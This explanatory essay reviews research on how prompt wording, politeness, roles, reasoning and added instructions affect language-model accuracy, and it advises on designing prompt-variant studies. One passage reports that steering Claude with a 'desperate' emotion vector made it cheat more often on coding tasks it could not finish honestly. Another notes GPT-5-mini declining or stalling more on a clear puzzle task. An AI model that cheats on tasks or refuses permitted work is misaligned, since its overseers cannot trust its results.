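Most of the correlations between perplexity and accuracy are negative, but they are strong on some tasks and absent on others. Choosing prompts with low perplexity raised accuracy by about two points on average. Familiarity may not be the only reason the better news prompt works, since it also specifies that the answer should be a label.

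Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested the idea with 550 handwritten prompts that varied one grammatical feature or synonym at a time. Perplexity, prompt length, word frequency and ambiguity did not generally explain accuracy across the five models and six datasets. One model, OPT-IML-30B, had been trained on instructions that mostly used the word "review" for film reviews. Its accuracy on IMDB was 88.8% when the prompt used "review" and 92.9% when it used the rarer "appraisal".

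Both studies tested OPT-30B on IMDB, but the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.22 for Gonen and colleagues and −0.37 for Leidinger and colleagues. Each result goes against its own paper's conclusion. The relationship seems to depend on which wordings the researchers wrote.

Both studies scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, and in later tests this method exaggerated the effects of wording. A predictable prompt may have helped partly by making a label a more natural continuation.

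Familiarity doesn't explain much about roles either. Zheng and colleagues found only weak links between a role's accuracy and its word frequency, its similarity to the question or the prompt's perplexity. The highest correlation for similarity in any model was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in accuracy between roles in that model. The hypothesis also gives little reason to expect courtesy to matter, because "Answer this question" and "Please answer this question" are both ordinary English.

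### Habits learned in later training

After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers train it to reply as an assistant, often using people's ratings of its replies. If raters favor gentle, detailed replies when a user sounds upset, the model may learn to reply that way to prompts with similar wording. This habit could affect accuracy by changing how long the model works on a question, whether it refuses, or how it states its answer.

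Refusals are the most suggestive example. In the test of eight politeness levels, the rudest prompt sharply lowered the score of Llama-2's chat version but hardly affected the base version, which lacked the later training. This suggests that the later training caused the difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of the chat version's other training.

Later training can also make a model less sensitive to wording. In one test by Leidinger and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a sentence from a film review was positive, using "can", "must", "might" or another such verb. The average accuracy of OPT-30B ranged from 66% to 83% depending on the verb. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions stayed between 92.3% and 92.9%. Its training had included this dataset, which had probably fixed its answers to most of the questions, whatever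 the verb.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found a similar pattern across 50 open models. Larger size, training on example responses and worked examples in the prompt all lowered prompt sensitivity. Models that use all their parameters for every token were also less sensitive than those that use only some. The researchers split a model's output score into contributions from single words and from combinations of words, and found that all four factors tended to make the contributions involving only a few words more stable.

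### Single influential words

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) introduced the ZIP score in *Think or Step-by-Step?* to measure how much a model's answers depend on each word of an instruction. They tested instructions such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

1. Split the instruction at its spaces, so that "step-by-step" counts as one word.
2. Make altered versions for each word by replacing it with a synonym or a related word, or by deleting it. GPT-4 wrote the replacements, and filters removed versions that were ungrammatical or too different in meaning. About nine versions per word remained.
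3. Give the model each test problem with the original instruction and with every altered version.
4. Compare the answers, and record 1 if an altered version leads to a different answer from the original and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Average these marks over the versions and the problems, and multiply by 100.

For $N$ problems and $k$ altered versions of word $w$, with $d_{tj}$ as the mark for version $j$ on problem $t$,

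$$\text{ZIP}(w) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_{tj} .$$

Suppose one altered version of the prompt replaces "breath" with "pause", another replaces it with "look", and the problem is whether 29 is prime. If the model answers "prime" with the original and with "pause", but "composite" with "look", then "breath" scores 50 on this problem because one of the two replacements changed the answer. If neither replacement changes the answer on three other problems, the overall score for "breath" is the average across all four, 12.5.

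The next table shows the highest-scoring word in "Let's think step-by-step" for GPT-4o mini on three sets of problems.

| Problems | Accuracy (%) | Word | ZIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 68.3 | step-by-step | 28.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.6 | step-by-step | 5.8 |
| General reasoning (BIG-bench) | 96.9 | think | 3.8 |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions have more effect on harder tasks. Under the log-odds model, a simpler explanation is that a language model with 68% accuracy has more borderline questions, so almost any change to the prompt will alter more answers. Some answers would have changed without any edit, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.5. They compared each word's score with repeated runs of the original instruction, and the words in the table passed that test. But in another instruction, the top three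 words for the algebra problems scored 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3, so no single word stood out.

The score counts changed answers, whether they become right or wrong, so a high score also doesn't mean that a word is helpful. "Step-by-step" scored highest in the "deep breath" instruction on both sets of mathematics problems, yet GPT-4o mini's accuracy improved in one test when the researchers deleted it.

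### Following a wording through the layers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tracked how different wordings affect hidden states in 11 small open models. They used 12 templates for each of 500 questions per dataset. If switching to another template changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the log-probability of the right answer changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p \approx g \cdot \Delta h, \qquad |g \cdot \Delta h| \le \|g\|\,\|\Delta h\| .$$

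Here $g$ is the gradient, which measures how much the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large change in the hidden state can still leave the answer unchanged if it is perpendicular to $g$.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states for two templates grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, in which representations of the same kind of object moved closer together over most of the layers. The comparison is imperfect because they scaled only the image representations to a length of 1. The distances between hidden states may have grown partly because the states themselves became larger.

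They also intervened while a model processed one wording, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from another wording and then letting the calculation continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the average gap between wordings in the log-probability of the right answer fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. A gap of 2.49 means the right answer was about 12 times as probable under one wording as under the other, and a gap of 0.73 means about twice as probable.

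The experiment shows that changing the hidden state changes the effect of wording, but the method itself causes part of the reduction in that effect. The copied state comes from the prompt used for comparison, and copying it at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the original wording can have an effect. The experiment also does not explain why two wordings produce different states.

These gaps probably also overstate the shift in $m$. Some templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the options, where a letter is a less natural next token. The second kind could therefore lower the probability of every letter without changing which is most likely. The log-probabilities of wrong options changed by about as much as those of right ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

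### Representations of emotions and characters

A polite or hostile phrase might also activate patterns inside the model that correspond to particular emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 171 emotion words. For "afraid", for example, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about frightened characters, averaged the hidden states over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral text.

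The resulting *emotion vectors* respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In prompts where a user mentioned taking Tylenol and only the dose differed, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous, and the "calm" vector became less active.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect behavior by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. For an activity with a 50% chance of being chosen, the average "blissful" change would raise that chance to 77%, and the "hostile" change would lower it to 15%.

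These shifts are close in size to those in the first table, but they don't show that politeness has such an effect. The activities had no right answer, and the researchers may have added a much stronger signal than "please" would produce.

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that some of the effects were on the quality of work. On programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, steering with "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes without any emotional language in its reply, while "calm" made it cheat less. The summary also reports that the vectors come from the initial training on text, but that later training affects when they become active. For Sonnet 4.5, later training raised the activity of "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered that of "enthusiastic". This somewhat supports the idea of learned habits,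 though again it doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found something similar in three open models, where steering usually changed the emotion the model recognized in a text to the intended one. Like the choice between activities, this tested the model's judgments about emotion, not its accuracy on other tasks.

To link these patterns to politeness, an experiment would have to show that a polite phrase activates one of them and that blocking that pattern removes the phrase's effect on accuracy. A model can also represent a user's tone without any change in accuracy, as most models did in the test of frustrated speech.

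Roles may work in a related way. Anthropic compares the assistant to a character the model plays using what it learned about people from human writing. When the model writes a story, the same emotion vectors temporarily track a character's emotions. "You are a lawyer" might activate patterns learned from lawyers' writing, but the emotion experiments are only indirect evidence of this.

### Would reasoning first reduce the effect?

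A model that works through a problem before answering may turn a borderline question into a settled one. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 when a model answers an algebra problem directly. A shift of −1.5 lowers its chance of being right from 62% to 27%. If the model first writes out its working and reaches "x = 12", $m$ for the matching option might be 6, and the same shift would lower the chance only from 99.8% to 98.9%.

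This protection depends on the model's reasoning reaching the same result under both wordings. If an instruction to answer "immediately" makes the model skip a step, or a role leads it to choose a different method, the reasoning could pass the effect of the wording on to the final answer or even increase it.

Prompt wording made little difference to the strongest models in Ku's study. All eight models in the study reason before they answer. Ku gave them a bare question, an expert role with a detailed method, or an instruction to reply with only a letter, which still allowed them to reason first. With these prompts, in that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, the tests showed that any differences were smaller than two points.

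But the small models in that study also reasoned, and many of their results still changed when Ku shuffled the options. Having settled answers seems to matter more than producing reasoning text. Ku also turned reasoning off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy by 2.5 to 3.4 points on the larger question set. However, Ku did not compare the effect of wording with and without reasoning.

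Other evidence is mixed. GPT-5 nano's accuracy varied far less with tone when it reasoned first, although the prompts had changed too. Typos hurt Claude Opus 4.5 almost as much when it wrote out its reasoning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that reasoning and non-reasoning models responded almost identically to small edits in programming tasks, but some of those edits changed the correct answer. In *ReasonIF* (2025), rewording an instruction about how to reason did not significantly change how often three reasoning models obeyed it, but this result measures obedience rather than accuracy.

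*The Brittle Compass* (2026) reports that reasoning models were less stable than non-reasoning models when analyzing Slovak news coverage of migration. On finding the places mentioned in a text, the lowest score was 0.49 for the reasoning models and 0.77 for the non-reasoning models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups contained different models, so a single weak model could explain the gap.

The clearest evidence against the idea that reasoning makes answers steadier would come from testing one model with its reasoning on and off. If rewording the prompt changed as many answers in both modes, after allowing for random changes between repeated runs, something other than reasoning would have to explain the steadier answers.

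## Why can a short direct instruction beat an elaborate one?

If a model already understands a task, adding roles, rules and courtesies to the prompt usually helps little and can lower accuracy. This applies only to text that could be deleted without losing anything the task requires. A prompt that lists the permitted labels will normally beat a shorter one that doesn't, and some tasks need pages of definitions.

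Simple arithmetic shows why such text becomes a worse bet as models improve. Suppose a model gets a share $A$ of $n$ questions right with a bare prompt, and an added sentence corrects $f$ answers and spoils $b$. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad f \le n(1-A), \qquad b \le nA .$$

Suppose the sentence corrects a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils 2% of the right ones in each of two models. A model with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 10 and loses 1.2, so its accuracy rises by 8.8 points. A model with 97 right gains 0.75 and loses 1.94, so its accuracy falls by 1.2 points. The results differ because the stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

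### The prompting inversion

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported a reversal of this kind between two generations of OpenAI models. The models solved school word problems from GSM8K under three prompts. This study is separate from the role tests by Khan and colleagues.

| Prompt | What it added to the problem |
|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing |
| Step by step | "Let's think step-by-step to solve this", and a request to give the reasoning first and then a clear final answer |
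| Rule-bound | The role of "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", and four rules: use only the numbers and relationships given, use no outside common sense, show all the arithmetic, and put the answer after "Final Answer:" |

The next table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Problems | Bare | Step by step | Rule-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
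| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion" and argues that the rules helped GPT-4o by stopping it from making unwarranted assumptions, but hurt GPT-5 by overriding its better understanding of ordinary language.

In the full GPT-5 test, however, the rule-bound prompt and the bare question each produced 1,238 correct answers. The rules therefore reduced GPT-5's accuracy only in comparison with the step-by-step prompt, a brief instruction that also beat the bare question.

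The evidence for the inversion is also stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. GPT-5 missed 48 problems with the step-by-step prompt and 79 with the rules. Even in the least favorable case, where it never missed the same problem under both prompts, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value below 0.01. GPT-4o missed seven problems with the step-by-step prompt and three with the rules. Even in the most favorable case, where the rules corrected four answers and spoiled none, p is 0.125, so GPT-4o's apparent improvement with the rules could easily be due to chance.

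GPT-4o's nine-point gain over the bare question is probably too large to be due to chance, but the scoring may have contributed. Khan's program looked first for "Final Answer:", which only the rule-bound prompt requested, and then for a boxed answer. If it found neither, it took the last number in the reply. An earlier version that always took the last number misread about 15% of replies. For example, it would take 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)". Khan reports that the improved program parsed over 99% of replies, so this error should be rare, but the program still relied on the last-number rule more for replies to the bare question than for the others.

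It is also unclear which GPT-5 model Khan tested and how. The version name in the paper is dated October 2024, but OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025. Khan reports a temperature of zero for every model, but Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, found that the GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1. Khan ran each problem once per prompt, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

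### A rule misapplied

In one of Khan's problems, a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt, then another 10% off the sale price, for a final price of $27. GPT-5 got this right with the step-by-step prompt. With the rules, it calculated the first sale price of $30 and stopped there, on the grounds that the problem hadn't stated "the sale price" as a number. The rule to use only the numbers given was meant to stop the model from inventing figures, but GPT-5 applied it to a figure it had just calculated.

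In another problem, a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Given the rules, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't determine the total, which is $70, because "the same price" might mean $2 a cup or $30 for the day. A third problem describes one phone as "two times older" than a phone that is a year old. The answer key doubles the age to get two years, while GPT-5 added two years to get three. (The paper gives the model's final answer as 12 in one place, but the working it quotes reaches 15.) All three mistakes come from phrases that people interpret with common sense, which the prompt prohibited.

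The idea that the rules protected GPT-4o has less support. In the clearest example, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends and each bag costs $2, so she spends $24. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the missing quarter a second time and got nine bags and $18. With the rules, it took the problem literally and got $24.

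Khan's other examples don't show this. In two of them, both prompts led to the right answer. In the fourth, the task is to find the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, and the stated rule is that each term adds its position to the previous one, which gives 18. But the numbers don't follow that rule. They rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next should be 17, the answer Khan marked wrong.

### Planning and pointing

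Schepanowski and Ling tested longer prompts on a task that was much harder for models. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 board, and the model has to list the moves that put them in order. The basic prompt gave the rules, the goal and the output format. A second prompt added three worked examples, and a third showed the same three boards solved by a search procedure. Four models attempted 50 puzzles with each prompt, without writing or running code.

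GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the basic prompt, 22% with the worked examples and 30% with the search procedure. The longer prompts did not help the other models. GPT-5-mini solved 8% with the basic prompt and fewer with either longer one, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one solved puzzle to none, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none with any prompt.

The differences are too small to support Schepanowski and Ling's conclusion that the longer prompts degraded GPT-5-mini and Gemini. GPT-5-mini solved at least one puzzle under every prompt, so it lost at most three out of 50, and Gemini lost one. GPT-5-Thinking's gain of about 11 puzzles is much better supported, but it came from worked examples as well as instructions, so it doesn't show what a longer instruction would do by itself.

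The way attempts failed is better evidence of harm. With both longer prompts, GPT-5-mini declined to give a solution or asked for clarification much more often. The examples may have made a clear task look more complicated than it was.

The researchers also gave models up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last valid board. Some prompts only presented that board as a new puzzle. Others added an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the most detailed also gave the number of moves in the best solution. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both reached their best success rate, 18%, with no explanation, though Gemini matched it once with the most detailed feedback. GPT-5-Thinking did best, at 68%, with the search procedure and the most detailed feedback. But with the worked examples, its success rate fell as the feedback became more detailed.

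Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, compared five prompts on a task about the words "this" and "that". In the task, two people face each other across a table with three plates of fruit, and one says, "Eat that plate." The model must say which fruit remains. The researchers ran each prompt on 20 questions, three times with each of five models in two languages, for a total of 3,000 answers. They judged the differences between prompts to be small, inconsistent and within the variation between runs.

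They did not mark the answers right or wrong, since people interpret "that" in different ways. But people almost never chose "All of the above", because one plate is now empty. The percentage of a model's answers that were "All of the above" is therefore a rough measure of error. The table gives this percentage for four of the models in English.

| Model | Bare | Answer format and brief reason | Step by step | "You are a household robot" | One worked example |
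|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 | 68 | 47 | 43 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 42 | 37 | 40 | 52 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 68 | 48 | 67 | 43 |

No prompt is best for every model, which supports the main conclusion. It is less clear whether all the differences are within run-to-run variation, because the paper reports no test of this. GPT-5.1 chose the option 20 percentage points more often when the prompt specified a format and asked for a reason. With 60 answers per prompt, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors if the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. It is also the largest of many differences, so it could be due to chance. In Chinese, the robot role left GPT-5.1's rate unchanged at 43%.

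### How added text can do harm

An added instruction can conflict with something the model needs to do. Khan's rules banned common sense on problems written in everyday language. Kumar and Dobariya's rude opening similarly demanded an immediate answer. Such conflicts are easy to miss in a long system message because each instruction looks sensible by itself. For instance, Anthropic asked Claude Code for less wordy replies and unintentionally made its code worse.

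Prescribing a procedure can also keep a model from using a better one. Schepanowski and Ling tried to make the 8-puzzle easier by giving models a list of the valid moves and asking for only the next move. A program made that move, updated the board and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every attempt, although the prompt included an instruction not to repeat moves.

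The researchers attribute this to weak planning. That's plausible, but the procedure may have made planning harder. When a model lists a whole solution in one reply, it can work out a sequence and follow it. Under the new procedure, showing the valid moves removed one source of error, but each request included only those moves, the current board and the previous move, so the model had to restart any longer plan at every step.

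A role may invite a style that doesn't suit the task. Xiao and colleagues found that expert roles made explanations less clear. But it's easy to blame a role for too much. In *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets*, Qi, Fu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label social media posts with up to 12 kinds of distorted thinking, such as overgeneralization, and it assigned far too many labels. The researchers suggest that the role of a psychologist may have made the model overly vigilant, but the replies they examined came from a prompt without that role.

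Their published scores also count against the explanation. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and *recall*, $R$, is the share of the correct labels that it finds, so $R/P$ is the number of labels the model assigned for each one in the answer key. In the zero-shot test, this ratio was 3.5 without a role (59.65/17.13) and 3.3 with the psychologist role (57.53/17.30). GPT-4 assigned too many labels either way, but slightly fewer with the role.

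Finally, an addition to the prompt can lead the model to reply in a form that the scoring program can't parse. When the prompt included the worked examples of the 8-puzzle, many more of Llama 3.1 8B's replies contained no list of moves to extract. Llama solved no puzzles with any prompt, so its score didn't change, but on an easier task the missing lists could look like a loss of ability. These problems need different remedies, so a tester should read some of the newly wrong replies before deciding what to cut.

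### Is there an exact optimum of detail?

Mikinka (2025), in *Universal Conditional Logic*, claims to have located the point beyond which more detail makes a prompt worse. The paper gives each prompt a specification level $S$ from 0 to 1 and predicts its quality as

$$Q(S) = \begin{cases} S/0.509 & \text{if } S \le 0.509 \\ 1-4(S-0.509)^2 & \text{if } S > 0.509 . \end{cases}$$

Quality should rise in a straight line up to 0.509 and then decline. The test compared five versions of a prompt for turning mathematics into text that a computer can read aloud. Eleven models had to return the result in JSON, a structured data format. For four of the versions, the observed quality is the share of replies in valid JSON.

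| Version | $S$ | Predicted quality | Observed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.30 | 0.589 | 0.727 |
| V2 | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.023 |
| V3 | 0.38 | 0.745 | 0.864 |
| V4 | 0.35 | 0.686 | 0.907 |
| V4.1 | 0.35 | 0.686 | 1.000 |

Every version has an $S$ below the supposed optimum of 0.509, so the data can't show that quality declines beyond it. Mikinka cites V2 as a case of too much specification, but V2's $S$ is only 0.40, where the formula predicts that quality is fairly good and still rising with $S$.

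V2's observed score of 0.023 is the share of its replies with correct content, while 84.1% of its replies were valid JSON. V2 did fail, but its score isn't comparable with the other four because it measures something different.

Even without V2, the formula fits badly. Its average error on the other four versions is 0.198, although the paper elsewhere reports 0.003. Ignoring $S$ and always predicting the average quality of those four versions, 0.875, would give an average error of only 0.079. The data don't support the formula, so the figure of 0.509 is useless as a guide to prompt length.

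The change from V4 to V4.1 is more informative, and it favors adding text. Mikinka added one emphatic sentence instructing the models to output only JSON, and valid replies rose from 39 of 43 to 44 of 44. Llama 4 Scout had failed with all the earlier versions, so it probably accounts for all four failures. The added sentence made the prompt work for Scout, while the other models were already producing valid JSON.

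### When more text helps

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Chinese Medical Named Entity Recognition* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains from longer prompts. The models had to find medical terms in Chinese patient records and give the type of each. The bare prompt asked for the terms and types without listing the permitted types. A second prompt added the role of a medical expert, a third named the task and listed the five types, and a fourth did both.

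The scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

| Model | Bare | Role | Task and types | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.572 | 0.583 | 0.633 | 0.648 |
| GLM-130B | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.746 | 0.775 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.641 | 0.703 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.773 | 0.792 |

Naming the task and its types raised F1 by 0.06 to 0.13. This fits the claim at the start of the section, because the bare prompt left out information the task required. Without the type names, a model might reasonably call a medicine a "drug" when the answer key calls it a "treatment".

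Assigning a role raised F1 for all four models, and it still added 0.015 to 0.029 when the prompt already listed the types. These smaller gains are about the size of the variation between runs, but all of them are positive. Part of the gain may come from the role sentence also telling the model that the text was an electronic medical record. A prompt with that fact and no role would have tested this.

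Qi and colleagues' study allows a similar comparison on two tasks. On the first, identifying posts that show a high risk of suicide, GPT-4's F1 for the high-risk class was 71.7% with the bare request and 73.4% when the prompt described the social media setting, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.094). Both scores are not far above the 65% or so that a program would get by labelling every post high-risk, because almost half the posts were.

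On the second task, labeling distorted thinking, GPT-4 scored 26.6% with the bare request, and adding the psychologist role did not change the score. When the prompt defined the 12 labels and gave typical cases, the score rose to 40.4%. The typical cases resemble worked examples, so the gain may not come from the definitions alone. Further additions did not raise the score, which was 39.0% with the role and the social media setting added, and 32.8% when the prompt also included two labeled posts per category. A smaller model trained on 2,725 labeled posts scored 76.1%.

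These studies don't consistently show that smaller models benefit more from explanation. In the medical test, the smallest model gained least from the list of types. Çelebi and Penczynski's full codebook helped GPT 5.4 more than GPT 5.4-nano on the level-k tasks, and Mistral 7B classified scanned pages best with no definitions. A small model may lack information that a large one has, but it may also be worse at using that information when a prompt supplies it.

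### Building a prompt from the bare request

Given these results, it makes sense to start with the bare request and keep each added sentence only if it helps. The parcel company from the earlier section could begin with "Label this email 'complaint' or 'question'." and test each addition on the same 200 emails. The counts below are invented. Each row adds one sentence to the current prompt.

| Proposed sentence | Corrected | Spoiled | Total correct | Decision |
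|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare request) | – | – | 150 | Start here |
| "Reply with one word." | 12 | 1 | 161 | Keep |
| "An email that reports a problem is a complaint, even if it ends in a question mark." | 19 | 5 | 175 | Keep |
| "You are an experienced customer service agent." | 6 | 5 | 176 | Drop |
| "Use only what the email explicitly states." | 5 | 14 | 166 | Drop |

The format instruction and the definition each correct many more emails than they make wrong, with p-values below 0.01 in the exact test. The role corrects six emails and makes five wrong, and that gain of one could be due to chance. If the company kept every sentence that raised the total by one, it would gradually fill the prompt with text that has no effect.

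The last rule repeats the mistake in Khan's prompt, though it sounds prudent. A customer who writes "My parcel was supposed to come on Monday" hasn't explicitly reported a problem, so a model that follows the rule strictly may no longer call the email a complaint. The company should drop the rule even though the exact test gives only p = 0.06, because a rule should stay in the prompt only if there is evidence that it helps, and the evidence here suggests that it hurts.

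A company that simply prefers a polite prompt can keep "please" without testing whether it improves accuracy. It can also keep a role that sets the tone of replies to customers, provided that a check shows no loss of accuracy.

Once the prompt seems finished, the company should remove each kept sentence in turn and run the emails again, because a sentence that helped early on may be redundant after a later addition. It should then test the final version on new emails, because it chose the sentences for their success on the first 200.

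Switching to a new model is a reason to trim the prompt again, and the saved emails make it easy to find which instructions are no longer needed. The rules most worth rechecking are those written to correct an older model's mistakes. The newer model may not make those mistakes, but the rules will still affect its output.

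## How should a study of prompt variants be designed and reported?

Suppose a publisher uses a language model to answer multiple-choice geography questions. The publisher wants to know whether the prompt should include a role ("You are a geographer."), a clarifying statement ("Size means area, and a country means a member state of the United Nations.") and the word "please". It has 2,500 questions with known answers.

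The publisher first has to decide which questions the result should apply to. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not the second. The publisher will write new questions next year, so it needs the second measure.

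A study team should also write down its plan before it sees any results, including the smallest difference that would change its decision, which here is two percentage points. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, calls this preregistration. The paper's version includes reviewing a draft of the results report before the testers set up the model. A draft with blank spaces for the numbers makes it harder to change the main comparison later.

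### Crossing the three factors

Each addition can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. This is a *factorial design*. The table shows invented accuracy figures in percent.

| Prompt | Without the clarifying statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 78.0 | 83.2 |
| "Please" | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| Role | 79.4 | 83.4 |
| Role and "please" | 79.6 | 83.4 |

Let $y_{rcp}$ be the accuracy of a prompt, where $r$, $c$ and $p$ are 1 if the role, the clarifying statement and "please" are present and 0 if they aren't. The *main effect* of the role is its average effect over the four pairs of prompts that differ only in the role:

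$$E_R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c,p}\left(y_{1cp}-y_{0cp}\right)$$

This is 0.8 points. The same calculation gives 4.5 points for the clarifying statement and 0.1 for "please". An *interaction* is a change in one addition's effect when another is present. For the role and the clarifying statement it is

$$E_{RC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\left[(y_{11p}-y_{01p})-(y_{10p}-y_{00p})\right],$$

which is −1.2 points, because the role adds 1.4 points without the clarifying statement and only 0.2 with it. One possible reason is that "geographer" hints that size means area, and the hint is redundant once the prompt says so.

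A study that compared only the role with the bare request would have found the 1.4-point difference and might have attributed it to expertise. Çelebi and Penczynski guarded against this by crossing their role with a sentence that named the kind of experiment.

### Several wordings and some controls

A study that uses only one wording per condition can't separate the effect of "please" from the effect of the particular sentence around it. It could instead use five versions of each prompt component. Version 2, for example, might use "Choose the right option." as the request and "You work as a geographer." as the role. Each version produces all eight prompts, for a total of 40, and prompts are compared only with others from the same version. Comparing the five bare requests with each other also shows how much paraphrasing alone affects performance.

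Running 40 prompts on 2,200 questions would require 88,000 answers. Randomly assigning 440 of the questions to each of the five versions, and running only that version's eight prompts on them, would require 17,600.

The table lists further controls, with fillers that match the additions in number of words.

| Control | Text | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The bare request again | Answers change between runs anyway |
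| Filler for the role | "Here is a question." | Any short opening has this effect |
| Topic hint | "This question concerns geography." | The role helps by naming the topic |
| Filler for the clarifying statement | "Our editors wrote this question last spring, and it appeared in the summer issue." | Any longer text has this effect |
| Filler for "please" | "Now answer this question." | Any extra opening word has this effect |

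Repeating the bare request is necessary even at temperature zero. The International Network notes that answers can still vary because of how a provider groups requests for processing, and Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8% to 12% of classifications changed when testers ran the same prompt 30 to 50 times. If two runs of the bare request differ in correctness on 4% of questions, and "please" differs from the bare request on 4.5%, then "please" itself is changing very few answers.

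Li and colleagues show the value of a matched control. In scenarios about small emergencies, they inserted a rule that people and animals come before property into the models' reasoning. This raised the rate of putting the person or animal first by 19 to 38 points, while matched factual reminders moved choices 0.7 to 5.2 points towards the object. Where the models had written such rules unprompted, neutralizing them lowered the rate by 10 to 15 points, but paraphrasing them didn't lower it. Together, the two tests make it hard to argue that any inserted text would have had the same effect.

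The text that all the prompts share also needs checking. Luz de Araujo and Roth ended their prompts with an instruction that began "Please provide only". That is harmless in a study of roles, but in a study of politeness it would make every condition polite, as happened in the 50-question study of rudeness. The instruction "Reply with one letter." avoids the problem. The publisher should also check whether the chat template inserts a default system message that already assigns a role.

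The order of the answer options can also create a false effect. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that the correct answer was option A in all 500 of their prepared TruthfulQA questions. Always answering A would have scored 100%, but scored 23.8% after they shuffled the options. On the unshuffled questions, a prompt that merely made a model favor the first option would have looked like a large improvement. Researchers should shuffle each question's options once and keep that order for every prompt.

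### Choosing a prompt on one set and scoring it on another

If the publisher chooses the highest-scoring prompt to use and reports that score, it repeats the error of reporting the best of many results, which inflated some of the gains from roles. The International Network advises testers to adjust prompts on questions that they don't use for the final result, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

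The guide suggests examining two to five questions by hand, adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the set, and scoring the final prompt on the other 20–30%. In this study, that would leave 500 to 750 questions for scoring, too few to detect differences smaller than three to four points. The guide adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages. The publisher has only a few prompts to adjust, so it can use 300 questions for that and keep 2,200 for scoring.

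The publisher can also use the 300 questions to read the replies, correct the rule for answer extraction, and estimate how often two prompts disagree, which the next calculation requires.

### How many questions?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population. To detect a difference $D$ between two scores on the same questions, a tester needs

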